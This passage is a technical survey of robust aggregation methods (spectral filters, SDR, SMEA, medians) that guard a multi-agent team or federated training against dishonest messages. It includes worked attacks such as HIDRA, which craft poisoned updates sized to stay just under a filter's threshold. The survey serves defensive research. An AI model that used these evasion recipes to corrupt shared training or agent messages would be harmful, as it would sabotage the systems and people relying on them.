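If honest messages have variance 1 in every direction and the largest eigenvalue is 1 + λ, the plain mean's distance from the honest average is at most

√(ε(λ + ε)/(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.25, the limit is 0.34 whether the messages have 3 entries or 4,096. So the receiver can check the plain mean by computing one eigenvalue. If it is close to 1, the mean is safe to use even if some messages are dishonest. If it is much larger, its eigenvector gives the direction in which to search for the dishonest messages.

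Diakonikolas and Kane stress that the receiver doesn't need to find every dishonest message. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 messages of length 64 are dishonest, and each is at distance 8 from the honest mean, the usual distance for an honest message, in its own random direction. Nobody could pick them out, but their effects nearly cancel, and they move the mean by only about 0.04. Dishonest messages can move the mean far only if they are offset in a common direction, and this raises the variance in that direction.

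### One round of the filter

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, give a template for the filter:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the messages.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue and its direction. If the eigenvalue is close to its normal value for honest messages, output the mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, score each message by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
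4. Remove the messages with the highest scores and return to step 1.

Some versions reduce the weight of high-scoring messages instead of removing them.

In the earlier attack, every entry of a dishonest message is 1. With 10,000 messages of length 64, of which 8,000 are honest and have independent standard normal entries, the coordinate-wise median is off by 2.5. The attack can't be detected from the variance of each entry over all the messages, which is 0.96, slightly below the honest value of 1.

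Apart from sampling noise, 63 of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues are 0.8, and the other is 0.8 + 0.16 × 64 ≈ 11.0. This large eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which all the entries rise together. If all 10,000 messages were honest, the largest eigenvalue would be about 1.17, because sampling noise always makes the variance in some direction look slightly larger than it is.

Along this direction, the honest messages are spread around 0 with standard deviation 1, the dishonest ones are all at 8, and the mean of all messages is 1.6. Each dishonest message is therefore 6.4 from the mean. An honest message is that far away only if it falls below −4.8, which has a probability of less than one in a million. The filter can therefore remove the 2,000 dishonest messages and almost certainly no honest ones. On the next pass, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.19, and the filter outputs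 the average of the honest messages.

Dishonest senders can make their messages harder to detect by keeping them closer to the honest ones. The table shows three versions of the attack against a filter that stops when the largest eigenvalue is below 1.25. The errors in the table leave out sampling noise, which adds about 0.09 to the error of the honest average.

| Every entry of a dishonest message | Its distance from the honest mean | Largest eigenvalue | Error of plain mean | Error of coordinate-wise median | Error of filter |
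|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 0.32 |

When every dishonest entry is 0.375, the dishonest messages overlap with the honest ones. Along the widest direction, the dishonest messages are 2.4 from the mean. A normal distribution would put about 1.6% of messages at least that far out, but the actual share is 23%, so the filter cuts at that point. It removes all the dishonest messages and about 300 honest ones, mostly from the opposite side of the mean. Losing those honest messages leaves an error of 0.08.

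Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the filter works better when it measures distances from the median of the positions along the widest direction, because the dishonest messages have shifted the mean towards themselves. With that change, the filter in this example would remove fewer honest messages, about 80, and the error would fall to 0.02.

When every dishonest entry is 0.2, the filter removes nothing. It outputs the plain mean, whose error of 0.32 is just under the inequality's limit of 0.34. The coordinate-wise median does worse than the plain mean in all three rows. The median would do better if the dishonest senders sent huge numbers, but the filter would remove those at once.

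### Which messages to remove

The filter inevitably removes some honest messages, so the proofs only require that it remove more dishonest messages than honest ones. For Gaussian messages, the receiver compares the share of messages beyond each possible cutoff with the share that a normal distribution allows. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if the largest eigenvalue is too high, more than two thirds of the messages beyond some cutoff are dishonest.

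This comparison fails if honest messages may contain occasional very large values, because there is no normal tail to compare with. The filter can instead choose its cutoff at random. In one version, it considers only the highest-scoring share ε of messages and removes each with probability proportional to its score. On average, this removes at least as many dishonest messages as honest ones. The highest-scoring message is always removed, so the process ends, but an unlucky run can discard too many honest messages. The basic proof guarantees a good result with probability at least two thirds.

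Reducing each message's weight in proportion to its score gives the same result every time, unlike random removal. Diakonikolas and Kane report that it is somewhat slower in practice, because it may take as many rounds as there are dishonest messages, while random removal usually takes only a few.

### The guarantees and their conditions

The filter's error depends on what the receiver can assume about honest messages. The last three columns show how many messages are needed when a fifth are dishonest, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

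| Honest messages | Order of the error | Messages needed | d = 10 | d = 64 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or sub-Gaussian, known covariance | ε√(log(1/ε)) | d/ε² | 250 | 1,600 | 102,400 |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | d/ε | 50 | 320 | 20,480 |

The proofs rely on a property called stability. A set of honest messages is stable if removing any small share of them barely changes their average or their variance in any direction. Without stability, an attacker could do harm by choosing which honest messages to replace, and the filter could do harm by removing the wrong ones. Removing the most extreme fifth of a large set of Gaussian messages from one end of one direction moves the average by 0.35 at any message length. The condition on n ensures that stability holds in all directions at once.

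The error for Gaussian messages is slightly above the best possible order, ε. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a more elaborate filter that reaches order ε when dishonest senders can only add messages. If the attacker can inspect the honest messages and replace some of them, a broad class of algorithms would need more than polynomial time to reach order ε.

The sample size of d/ε² comes from the chance variation in the largest eigenvalue. For n honest Gaussian messages, the largest eigenvalue is about (1 + √(d/n))². With 1,600 messages of length 64, that is 1.44, so the filter has to accept eigenvalues up to about 1.44 and misses attacks that keep the largest eigenvalue below that. This gets worse as n falls, and it becomes a different kind of problem when there are fewer messages than entries in each message.

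The receiver also needs to know the scale of honest variation. If it sets the threshold too low, the filter will keep removing honest messages, and if it sets it too high, dishonest senders can shift the mean further. For messages with bounded covariance, Diakonikolas and colleagues use a threshold of nine times the honest variance. With a fifth of the messages dishonest, the inequality then allows a shift of 1.43 standard deviations, which an attacker can achieve with identical messages placed 7.2 standard deviations from the honest mean. For Gaussian messages of up to 20 entries, the coordinate-wise median's worst-case shift is smaller than that. With a threshold of 1.25 times the honest variance, the filter allows a smaller shift than the median's worst case for messages of two or more entries.

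The recorded honest messages from the previous section can supply the scale, since rescaling by their covariance brings the normal eigenvalue close to 1. The filter commutes with rotations because the mean and covariance rotate with the messages. Rescaling therefore helps it with other re-encodings, just as it helps the geometric median.

Errors in the recorded covariance make the estimate somewhat less accurate. For a related method, Bateni and colleagues show that a relative error of γ in that covariance adds a term of order √(εγ) to the estimation error. For ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, this term is about 0.14 before constants. When γ is of order 1, the guarantee weakens to order √ε, the same as when the covariance is only assumed to be bounded.

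Finally, the proofs require ε to be below a constant that is usually much smaller than 1/5, the value of ε when one sender in a team of five is dishonest.

### Halving the dimension

Lai, Rao and Vempala published another method in 2016, at about the same time as the first filter. It keeps the plain mean in the directions where the variance looks normal and sets the other directions aside for further treatment. As Diakonikolas and Kane describe it, the method works as follows:

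1. Remove messages that are obviously too far away. The trace of the covariance matrix is then close to its honest value, d.
2. Sort the directions by variance. No variance can be much below 1, because most messages are honest. If the total is close to d, the smaller half of the variances must therefore all be close to 1.
3. In those d/2 directions, use the plain mean. By the inequality above, it can't be far off.
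4. Project the messages onto the other d/2 directions and repeat until one direction is left, where a median is good enough.

A message of length 64 takes six halvings. In the attack with a 1 in every entry, the direction in which all entries rise together has by far the largest variance, so every halving keeps it. The final median along that direction is off by 0.32, the same error as for a single number.

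Each halving adds an error perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the squared errors add up over about log d rounds, and the total error is of order ε√(log(1/ε)) × √(log d). The error still depends on d, but with logarithms to base 2 the extra factor is only 2.4 at d = 64 and 3.5 at d = 4,096, compared with 8 and 64 for the coordinate-wise median.

Bateni and colleagues refined this method into spectral dimension reduction (SDR). Each round keeps roughly 1/e of the directions, where e ≈ 2.72, so a message of length 64 shrinks to 24, 9, 4, 2 and then 1. Before ranking the directions, SDR discards messages too far from the geometric median and subtracts the known covariance of the honest messages. It needs only an upper limit on the share of dishonest messages, and its output stays bounded as long as that share is below half. Its proven error bound still has a factor of √(log d), but Bateni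 and colleagues suspect that this comes from their proof and not from the method.

### How well the methods work on synthetic data

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on synthetic Gaussian data with ε = 0.1 and d from 100 to 400. They used n = 10d/ε² samples, or 100,000 to 400,000. The honest samples had a mean of 1 in every entry. Half of the dishonest samples had entries that were randomly 0 or 1. The other half were 0 everywhere except in the first two entries, which sometimes took larger values.

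The filter's error was almost the same as that of the average of the honest samples. The method of Lai, Rao and Vempala also did well, with a somewhat larger error. The errors of the plain mean, the geometric median and two simpler ways of discarding outliers all grew with the dimension d.

The comparison left out the coordinate-wise median, but we can calculate its error from the description of the noise. A dishonest entry is usually 0 when the honest mean is 1, which shifts the median by about 0.07 in each entry. The total Euclidean error is 0.7 at d = 100 and 1.4 at d = 400. The plain mean is off by about 1.5 at d = 400, so the median barely improves on it. The average of the honest samples is typically off by 0.03.

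These results needed some tuning. The theoretical cutoffs were so conservative that a naive implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore adjusted the cutoff until the filter removed a fraction between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the samples, which requires a good estimate of ε.

They also added artificial outliers to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans and used a version of the filter that estimates covariance matrices. Without outliers, a two-dimensional plot of these data resembles a map of Europe, and the filter largely recovered this plot. But it also removed the data of some real people, especially from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, so the filter treated them as outliers.

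Bateni and colleagues did include the coordinate-wise median. Their honest data were Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. In one experiment with n = 10d samples, they replaced a fifth of the samples (ε = 0.2) with copies of a single vector of length √d, pointing in the direction in which the honest samples varied least. As d increased, the errors of the coordinate-wise and geometric medians kept growing, while SDR's error stayed stable, like that of the average of the honest samples.

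The plots don't list the errors, but the one-entry calculation gives an idea of the gap. This attack moves the coordinate-wise median by about 0.29 in a typical entry, or 2.9 in Euclidean norm at d = 100. The average of the honest samples is off by about 0.35 at every d, because n grows in proportion to d.

In another experiment they fixed d at 60, placed the centre of the outliers 15 from the honest mean, and increased n. SDR's error settled at the values below. The last column gives the largest shift any attack could cause in the coordinate-wise median when d = 60. The experiment's attack may not have been the worst one for SDR.

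| Dishonest share | SDR's error in the experiment | Worst-case shift of the coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 4.4 |
| 40% | 1.06 | 7.5 |

Other tests used only 100 samples. With outliers scattered at random, SDR stayed close to the average of the honest samples as d increased, while both medians fell behind. In all of these experiments, SDR used the true dishonest share and the true covariance, which a receiver in a real team would have to estimate.

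### Attacks on very long vectors

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, object that the filter takes too much computation when the vectors are as long as a neural network's list of weights. The number of operations needed to find the largest eigenvalue of a d × d matrix exactly grows as d³. They estimate that this takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for d = 10,000. A small image classifier has about 300,000 weights, and a large language model has billions.

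Practical implementations avoid this by splitting each vector into chunks, typically of 1,000 entries, and filtering each chunk separately. This brings back the dimension factor, for the same reason the coordinate-wise median has one. An attacker can shift every chunk by the most the filter allows, and the squared shifts add up across chunks. Since each shift is of order √ε and the number of chunks is proportional to d, the total shift is of order √(εd).

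Choudhary and colleagues turned this into an attack called HIDRA. In each chunk, the dishonest participants all send the same vector, pointing away from the honest average. They make it just short enough to keep the largest eigenvalue below the filter's threshold, so the filter removes none of them.

The HIDRA experiments had 100 participants, 20 of them dishonest, train image classifiers together. The filter's threshold was about 4.5 times the assumed honest variance. The attack cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 94% to 7%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. On pictures of clothing and on small colour photographs, accuracy fell by 70 and 62 percentage points. Earlier attacks had lowered accuracy by less than 5% against the same defence. HIDRA also worked when the attacker saw only the vectors of the participants it controlled, although the drop on colour photographs was then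 smaller, at 26 points.

Dividing the vectors into chunks weakens the bound more than the loose threshold does. With a threshold of 4.5 and a fifth of the vectors dishonest, the inequality limits the shift of an undivided vector to 0.96 honest standard deviations. The digit classifier has about 320,000 weights, or 320 chunks, so the total shift could reach about 17. If the honest vectors were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the coordinate-wise median's worst case would be about 180, still much worse than the chunked filter's.

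Choudhary and colleagues argue that the obstacle is fundamental. They construct a family of inputs for which any rule with a dimension-free error could also be used to find the direction of largest variance, with little extra computation. A fast rule of this kind would therefore give a fast way to find that direction, at least for these inputs. An earlier algorithm by Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge has a running time proportional to nd, but with a factor of 1/ε⁶, which is about 16,000 at ε = 0.2. It also requires solving a type of optimisation problem for which Choudhary and colleagues know of no efficient solver at large d.

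Two of the three researchers have since helped develop a possible answer, RandEigen, which filters whole vectors without dividing them into chunks (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*). It uses a fast randomised method to approximate the direction of greatest variance, so its running time grows roughly as nd. It also replaces the preset threshold with a check on whether further filtering changes the result, so it doesn't require the variance of the honest vectors in advance.

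RandEigen withstood HIDRA and nine other attacks. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by at most 2%. It ran about 15 times faster than the older filter at d = 1,000 and more than 300 times faster above d = 8,000. The proof that its error does not depend on dimension assumes ε below 1/12, but RandEigen also worked in experiments with ε = 0.2. Lee and colleagues note that limiting the shift at each training step may not stop every attack, since many small shifts could add up to what the attacker wants. Research on reducing the computation robust rules need for long vectors continues, for example in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026).

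Learned messages are short enough to avoid this problem. The longest message in the published cooperative teams listed earlier has 128 entries. Scaling down the 150-second estimate gives about 0.3 milliseconds for a matrix of that size. For a hidden state of 4,096 entries, the same scaling gives about 10 seconds, which is too slow to repeat at every step of a conversation between agents.

A receiver with few messages doesn't need to build the d × d covariance matrix. It can subtract the mean from each message, compute the dot product of every pair, and divide by n. The resulting n × n matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, and its leading eigenvector gives each message's position along the direction of greatest variance. For five messages of 4,096 entries, computing the dot products takes only about 100,000 multiplications. A team of five can therefore run the filter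 at any realistic message length, although it receives far fewer messages than the filter's guarantees assume.

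## Does spectral filtering still work when only a few messages arrive?

Spectral filtering in its published form does harm with five messages of length 64. Even five honest messages exceed its threshold, and it keeps removing messages until almost none are left. A corrected threshold fixes this when there are a few hundred messages, but with five it is so high that the filter catches only crude attacks. Searching through every group of four messages takes little compute and deals well with an obvious outlier. No method can pick out a dishonest message that lies at an ordinary distance from the others, but in a team this small, such a message does less harm than the honest messages' own sampling error.

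### Five honest messages already trip the filter

If five honest senders each send a message of length d = 64 whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, the average of the messages typically misses the population mean by √(d/n) = √(64/5) ≈ 3.6. No rule can remove this sampling error, which depends on the effective rank r and not on d itself. For Gaussian messages with variance 1 in the widest direction, Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020) prove in *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* that every rule has a worst-case error of at least order √(r/n) + ε.

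Having few messages also distorts the covariance matrix. Five messages vary in at most four directions, so the matrix has only four nonzero eigenvalues. These four account for most of the variance of all 64 entries, so they average 12.8 and usually lie between about 7 and 21, although the true variance is 1 in every direction.

The filter compares the largest eigenvalue of the messages' sample covariance with a threshold. The standard code sets this threshold at 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), about 2 for ε = 0.2 (Anderson and Phillips, 2025, *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*). With five honest messages, the eigenvalue always exceeds the threshold, so the filter starts removing them. Removing messages makes the problem worse, because the average nonzero eigenvalue is d/n, the dimension divided by the number of messages, and grows as n falls.

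| Honest messages left | Average nonzero eigenvalue | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 21 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 32 | 5.7 |
| 1 | none | 8.0 |

The filter stops only when one message remains, and it outputs that message. This more than doubles the error without any dishonest sender.

Shorter messages reduce the problem but don't remove it. If honest messages vary in only four directions, the largest eigenvalue for five messages averages about 1.9. This average is just under the threshold, so the filter would still often discard an honest message.

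### A dishonest message at an ordinary distance

If one of the five senders is dishonest, the average of the four honest messages misses the population mean by about 4.0. Even a rule that always removed the dishonest message and averaged the rest would therefore have that error.

The dishonest sender places its message at distance 8 from the population mean, as far as a typical honest message, but chooses the direction, such as the one with every entry equal to 1. In the plain mean of all five messages, the four honest ones contribute an error of about 16/5 = 3.2 in a random direction, and the dishonest one 8/5 = 1.6 in the chosen direction. These two errors are usually close to perpendicular, so the total error is about √(3.2² + 1.6²) ≈ 3.6, the same as with five honest messages.

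The size of the error hasn't changed, but the dishonest sender has chosen part of its direction. The average of five honest messages is typically off by 0.45 along any fixed direction, but now the error along the chosen direction is about 1.6. If the receiver's network responds to the sum of the entries, the sender can choose that direction and shift the sum by 12.8, which is 3.6 times its usual sampling error. A sender that sees the honest messages first can line its message up with their chance error and raise the total error to about 4.8.

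The five messages don't contain enough information to identify the dishonest sender. Honest messages with equal variance in every direction look the same after any rotation, so the distances among the five messages don't depend on the direction that sender picked. Spectral filtering, subset search, Krum and the geometric median use only those distances. If the sender also draws its distance from the honest range, these methods can't do better than guessing. A receiver that remembers earlier steps might notice a teammate that always pushes in the same direction, but an honest teammate with an unusual view of the task might do that too.

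The coordinate-wise median's error of 5.4, given earlier for this team, comes from a different attack, in which the dishonest sender puts very large numbers in every entry. Comparing it with the plain mean's 3.6 would be unfair, because the plain mean's error has no limit under that attack. The table shows the typical distance from the population mean under each attack.

| | Five honest messages | One message with every entry 1 | One message with very large entries |
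|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 3.6 | 3.6 | no limit |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

The plain mean is better in the first two columns and useless in the third. For a receiver trained on plain means, the distance should be measured from the honest average. Measured that way, the message of ones moves the plain mean by 1.8 and the median by 3.2.

So a plain mean needs a distance check to bound its error. The receiver doesn't know the population mean, but it can measure how far apart the messages are. Two honest 64-dimensional messages are usually between 9 and 13 apart. Suppose the receiver discards any message that is typically more than 14 from the others. The dishonest message can then be up to about 11.5 from the population mean, which brings the plain mean's error to 3.9, slightly below the 4.0 from averaging only the four honest messages. To set the cutoff, the receiver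 needs to know the normal scale of the messages, which it can estimate from recorded honest messages.

Statisticians usually dismiss filtering by distance, and they are right to when there are many messages. Dalalyan and Minasyan consider a rule that removes every point further than 2√d from the true mean and averages the rest. If the outliers all sit at one point at distance √d, they add an error of order ε√d, which doesn't shrink with more messages. With five messages, this added error is 1.6, less than half the sampling error of 3.6.

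The next table shows when finding the dishonest messages becomes worthwhile. The messages have length 64, and all the dishonest senders send the same vector at distance 8.

| Messages n | Dishonest f | Plain mean after a distance check | Average of the honest messages alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,600 | 320 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

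The last column is roughly the lowest error a filter could achieve. Perfect detection would reduce the error by about an eighth with 20 messages and by a factor of seven with 1,600. Both columns grow as √d, so longer messages don't change the comparison.

### Trying every group of four

A small team has few enough messages to search them more thoroughly than the filter does. Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), which Allouah and colleagues introduced for training on private data, tries every group of n − f messages. It computes each group's covariance matrix, picks the group whose largest eigenvalue is smallest, and outputs that group's average. It requires f, but not a threshold or the normal scale of honest messages.

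This example combines the first example's honest messages, A (1, 4, 2), B (2, 7, 3), C (4, 6, 8) and D (5, 3, 7), with the subtle dishonest message E (5, 7, 8).

| Message left out | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of the other four | 6.0 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 8.9 |

SMEA leaves out A's message and keeps the dishonest one, as minimum-diameter averaging does. Its error of 1.95 lies between the trimmed mean's 1.4 and the median's 2.4. If E instead sends the crude message (103, −45, 5), SMEA leaves it out and returns the exact average of the honest messages, which neither coordinate-wise rule does.

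Allouah and colleagues give SMEA's worst-case computation as the number of groups times d³, and the number of groups grows very quickly in large systems. In *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023) say that this limited the original tests to seven participants and a model with 69 parameters. They point to a newer method, CAF, whose computation grows in proportion to f instead of exponentially but still includes the factor d³. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) still used seven participants in all their experiments because SMEA scales poorly with n.

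For a team that exchanges only a few messages, checking every group takes little computation. Five messages with one dishonest sender give 5 groups, and ten messages with three dishonest senders give 120. The factor d³ also disappears, because the receiver can get the nonzero eigenvalues from a matrix of dot products, as with the filter. It computes the dot product of every pair of messages once, which takes about 1,000 multiplications for five messages of length 64 and about 3,500 for ten. For each group, it selects the group's rows and columns, subtracts the row and column averages, and finds the largest eigenvalue of a 4 × 4 or 7 × 7 matrix. An agent that receives 19 messages and guards against four dishonest senders has 3,876 groups to check, which is still feasible, but 100 messages with 20 dishonest senders give about 5 × 10²⁰ groups.

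**Typical error.** In the team of five with d = 64, SMEA drops a message with very large entries, so its error from the population mean is 4.0, compared with 5.4 for the median and 5.0 for the trimmed mean. If the dishonest message lies at distance 8, all the groups of four look alike, and SMEA drops it only about one time in five. The error from the population mean is still about 4.0, because SMEA averages four messages of ordinary size either way. The error from the honest average is 2.8 when SMEA keeps the dishonest message and 0 when it drops it. SMEA would usually drop a dishonest message at distance 10, so it acts like a fairly tight distance check that sets its own scale. Because it always discards a message, its error with five honest senders is about 4.0, compared with 3.6 for the plain mean.

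**Worst case.** Allouah and colleagues prove that SMEA's squared distance from the honest average is at most κ times the largest eigenvalue of the honest messages' covariance matrix, with

κ = 4f/(n − f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))².

For five messages with one dishonest, κ is 16/9 ≈ 1.78, so the error is at most 1.33 times the standard deviation in the widest direction. This κ multiplies the largest eigenvalue, whereas the trimmed mean's κ multiplies the trace. Four honest messages vary in at most three directions, so the trace is at most n − f − 1 = 3 times the largest eigenvalue. This is a tighter limit than the general factor of d given by Allouah and colleagues, which would be 64 here. If two rules have the same κ, one against the trace and the other against the largest eigenvalue, the second rule's error bound is therefore smaller by a factor of at most √3 ≈ 1.7.

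The constants matter as much as this factor. The table gives worst-case errors for five messages, one of them dishonest, in standard deviations along the direction of greatest variance.

| | Honest messages on a line | Honest messages spread equally over three directions |
|---|---|---|
| SMEA, published bound | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Trimmed mean, published bound | 1.63 | 2.83 |
| SMEA, true worst case | 1.15 | 1.15 |
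| Trimmed mean, true worst case | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The trimmed mean is better than SMEA in the true worst cases, although SMEA looks better by the published bounds, including the one that Allouah and colleagues prove for the trimmed mean.

A short argument gives SMEA's true worst case. If SMEA picks a group containing the dishonest message y, that group shares three messages with the honest group and has y in place of some honest message x. The two groups' averages then differ by a quarter of the distance from x to y. Let a be the distance, along the line from x to y, between x and the average of the three shared messages. The honest variance along that line is at least 3a²/16, so a is at most 2.31 standard deviations in the widest direction. SMEA chose the group with y because its largest eigenvalue was no bigger than the honest group's, so the same limit holds for y. The distance from x to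 y is then at most 4.62 standard deviations, so the two averages differ by at most 1.15 standard deviations.

This limit can be reached even when each message is a single number. If the honest messages are 0, 0, 0 and −1 and the dishonest one is 0.99, SMEA keeps the 0.99 and drops the −1. The honest average is −0.25 and the output is about 0.25, so the error is about 0.5, or 1.15 times the honest standard deviation of 0.43.

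The trimmed mean reaches its limit of 1.00 when the honest messages are (−3, 1, 1, 1), (1, −3, 1, 1), (1, 1, −3, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −3) and the dishonest one is (9, 9, 9, 9). The honest average is zero in every entry, but the trimmed mean outputs (1, 1, 1, 1). Its error is therefore 2, which equals the standard deviation of the honest messages in every direction in which they vary. SMEA would drop the dishonest message and make no error.

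When one of n messages is dishonest, the same steps give SMEA a worst-case error of 2/√(n − 2) standard deviations. The trimmed mean's worst-case error is at most √(r/(n − 2)) standard deviations, where r is the effective rank of the honest messages actually sent. SMEA therefore has the better guarantee only when r is above 4, which requires at least seven messages.

SMEA's κ contains no d, but its error can still grow with message length because the honest messages vary more in their widest direction as d grows. According to Boudou and colleagues, when every entry has independent noise, the honest spread that limits the attacker's influence on SMEA grows in proportion to 1 + √(d/(n − f)). For four honest messages of length 64, this factor is 5. In their tests with seven participants, longer vectors consistently gave worse results when the noise was small, though not at the square-root rate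 the theory suggests.

Dalalyan and Minasyan avoid listing the groups by weighting the messages instead. Their method starts from the geometric median and limits each message's weight to 1/(n − f). In each round, it chooses the weights that bring the largest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance as close as possible to its known value for honest messages, then moves the centre to the weighted average. For d = 64 and ε = 0.2, their formula gives 13 rounds. Their near-optimal error rate holds for dishonest shares up to about 28%, so it covers the case of one dishonest sender in five, which many proofs for spectral methods do not. But the bound still contains the sampling term √(r/n), which dominates when there are only five messages.

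### Correcting the threshold

Anderson and Phillips ran the main experimental study of these methods with few data points relative to the dimension. They trace the filter's failure to a missing term. For n honest Gaussian messages with unit variance, they replace the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

where t is a safety margin that they set to 10. The extra term √(d/n) vanishes when n is much larger than d, which is why earlier work could leave it out. They prove that honest data exceed the new threshold with probability at most 3 exp(−t²/8), provided that d/n is at most 16, n is at least 16 and t is at least 5.

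Their standard test used n = 500 points of dimension d = 500, of which f = 50 were corrupted, and measured each estimate's distance from the true mean. The last row of the table is the expected error of the average of the uncorrupted points, √(d/(n − f)).

| | n = 500, d = 500 | n = 200, d = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Spectral filter, original threshold | 13.5 | 17.1 |
| Spectral filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
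| Quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Average of the honest points | 1.05 | 1.67 |

The original threshold is 1.7 in both columns. The largest eigenvalue of honest data alone would be about 4 with 500 points and 6.7 with 200, so the original filter kept removing points until very few were left. The error of 20.8 is close to 22.4, the typical distance of a single point from the mean. With the corrected thresholds of 6.0 and 10.8, both methods came within a few hundredths of the honest average.

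Quantum entropy scoring is a 2019 variant of the filter. It scores points along all directions rather than only the widest one, and gives much more weight to directions with large variance. A single round can therefore remove outliers that lie in several directions.

Other methods did about as well on these data but took longer. The corrected filter took 0.2 seconds for 500 points, a method based on gradient descent took 82 seconds, and one that solves a sequence of optimisation problems took about 20 minutes.

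The coordinate-wise median, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and the geometric median did much worse than the spectral methods when Anderson and Phillips placed a tight cluster of outliers at distance √d, in a random direction so that no axis had an advantage. All three rules had much larger errors than the average of the honest points, even with thousands of points, and with heavy corruption they seemed to do worse than the plain mean. When corruption was light, splitting the data into ten chunks and taking the coordinate-wise median of the chunk averages did nearly as well as the spectral methods. This doesn't help a team of five, because each chunk would hold at most one message and the result would be the ordinary median.

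With uncorrupted Gaussian data, no method noticeably beat the plain mean, and the coordinate-wise median was slightly worse, especially in high dimensions. No method beat the plain mean when the attacker could only delete honest points, either. The spectral methods came close to it, but no method could recover the average that the full data would have given.

### Embeddings from real models

Gaussian data suit the filter because its threshold assumes that variance is equal in every direction. Anderson and Phillips also tested the methods on vectors from neural networks, which resemble learned messages more closely. They asked ChatGPT for 400 sentences that use the word "field" for farmland and 400 that use it for an area of study. They took the word's vector, which had 384 to 768 entries, from each of four language models. They then estimated the average farmland vector when up to 45% of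 the 400 vectors came from the other meaning.

The corrected filter failed badly on all four models, and it was much worse than the plain mean even when every vector had the same meaning. Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the honest average on all four, but only with an extra rule that stops the method once it has discarded more than twice the expected share of outliers. Without this rule, it was also much worse than the honest average. The rule hardly helped the filter.

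The filter's weakness is probably its assumption that every direction has the same variance. Anderson and Phillips didn't know the true covariance, so they divided the data by the square root of the average variance per entry. If vectors of length 768 had an effective rank of 20, the direction with the most variance would have about 38 times the average. The corrected threshold for 400 vectors of that length is about 8, so honest vectors would always exceed it. Learned messages with a low effective rank would cause the same problem, unless the receiver rescaled them using the full covariance of recorded honest messages.

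The image tests used 1,000 vectors of 512 to 2,048 entries, with pictures of dogs mixed into pictures of cats. Quantum entropy scoring again nearly matched the honest average, even when the vectors had twice as many entries as there were pictures. The filter failed again, and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean was much worse than the plain mean. The filter still failed with 5,000 vectors of length 512, so small samples aren't the only reason it fails on real vectors.

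The results were weaker for word vectors. With 100 vectors for pleasant and unpleasant words, quantum entropy scoring did best at lengths 200 and 300 but didn't reach the honest average. At lengths 50 and 100, other methods beat it. The corrected filter matched the plain mean.

One synthetic test is also relevant to learned messages, which can fall into clusters. When the honest data came from three separate Gaussian clusters, the filter and several other spectral methods got much worse as corruption increased. Anderson and Phillips suspect that these methods sometimes discarded a whole honest cluster. In a team, that cluster could be the messages from teammates that have seen something the others haven't.

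The smallest corrupted data sets in these experiments had 20 points. With d = 500, the ratio d/n was 25, so the corrected threshold's guarantee did not apply, but the corrected methods still did no worse than the plain mean. The tests on uncorrupted vectors used as few as 10 points. Nobody seems to have tested the corrected methods on five messages with one corrupted, where removing one message discards a fifth of the data.

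With n = 5, d = 64 and t = 10, the corrected threshold is about 82, but the guarantee doesn't cover n below 16. The longer formula from which Anderson and Phillips derive the threshold has no such condition and gives about 153. One dishonest message at distance D from the honest average adds 0.16D² to the variance along its direction, which suggests that it could be about 22 away without exceeding the threshold of 82, or about 31 away with the threshold of 153. An honest fifth message would typically be 9 away. The dishonest message could shift the plain mean by 4.5 or 6.2 from the honest average, whereas even the extreme attack moves the coordinate-wise median by only 3.6.

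A receiver could set a tighter threshold by simulating honest messages. For five Gaussian messages of length 64, the largest eigenvalue rarely exceeds 25, and a threshold of 25 would limit the shift to about 2.4. A distance cutoff of 14 gives a similar limit without computing eigenvalues.

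## What has been tested in teams that exchange learned messages?

In the experiments closest to this question, reinforcement-learning researchers have applied the robust step to the receiver's possible actions, which usually have far fewer coordinates than its messages. For language-model agents that share hidden states, researchers have tried to detect and drop corrupted states. None of these experiments takes a median or trimmed mean of the messages. The two main reinforcement-learning studies also keep the message length fixed within each task, so they don't directly test whether the error grows with √d.

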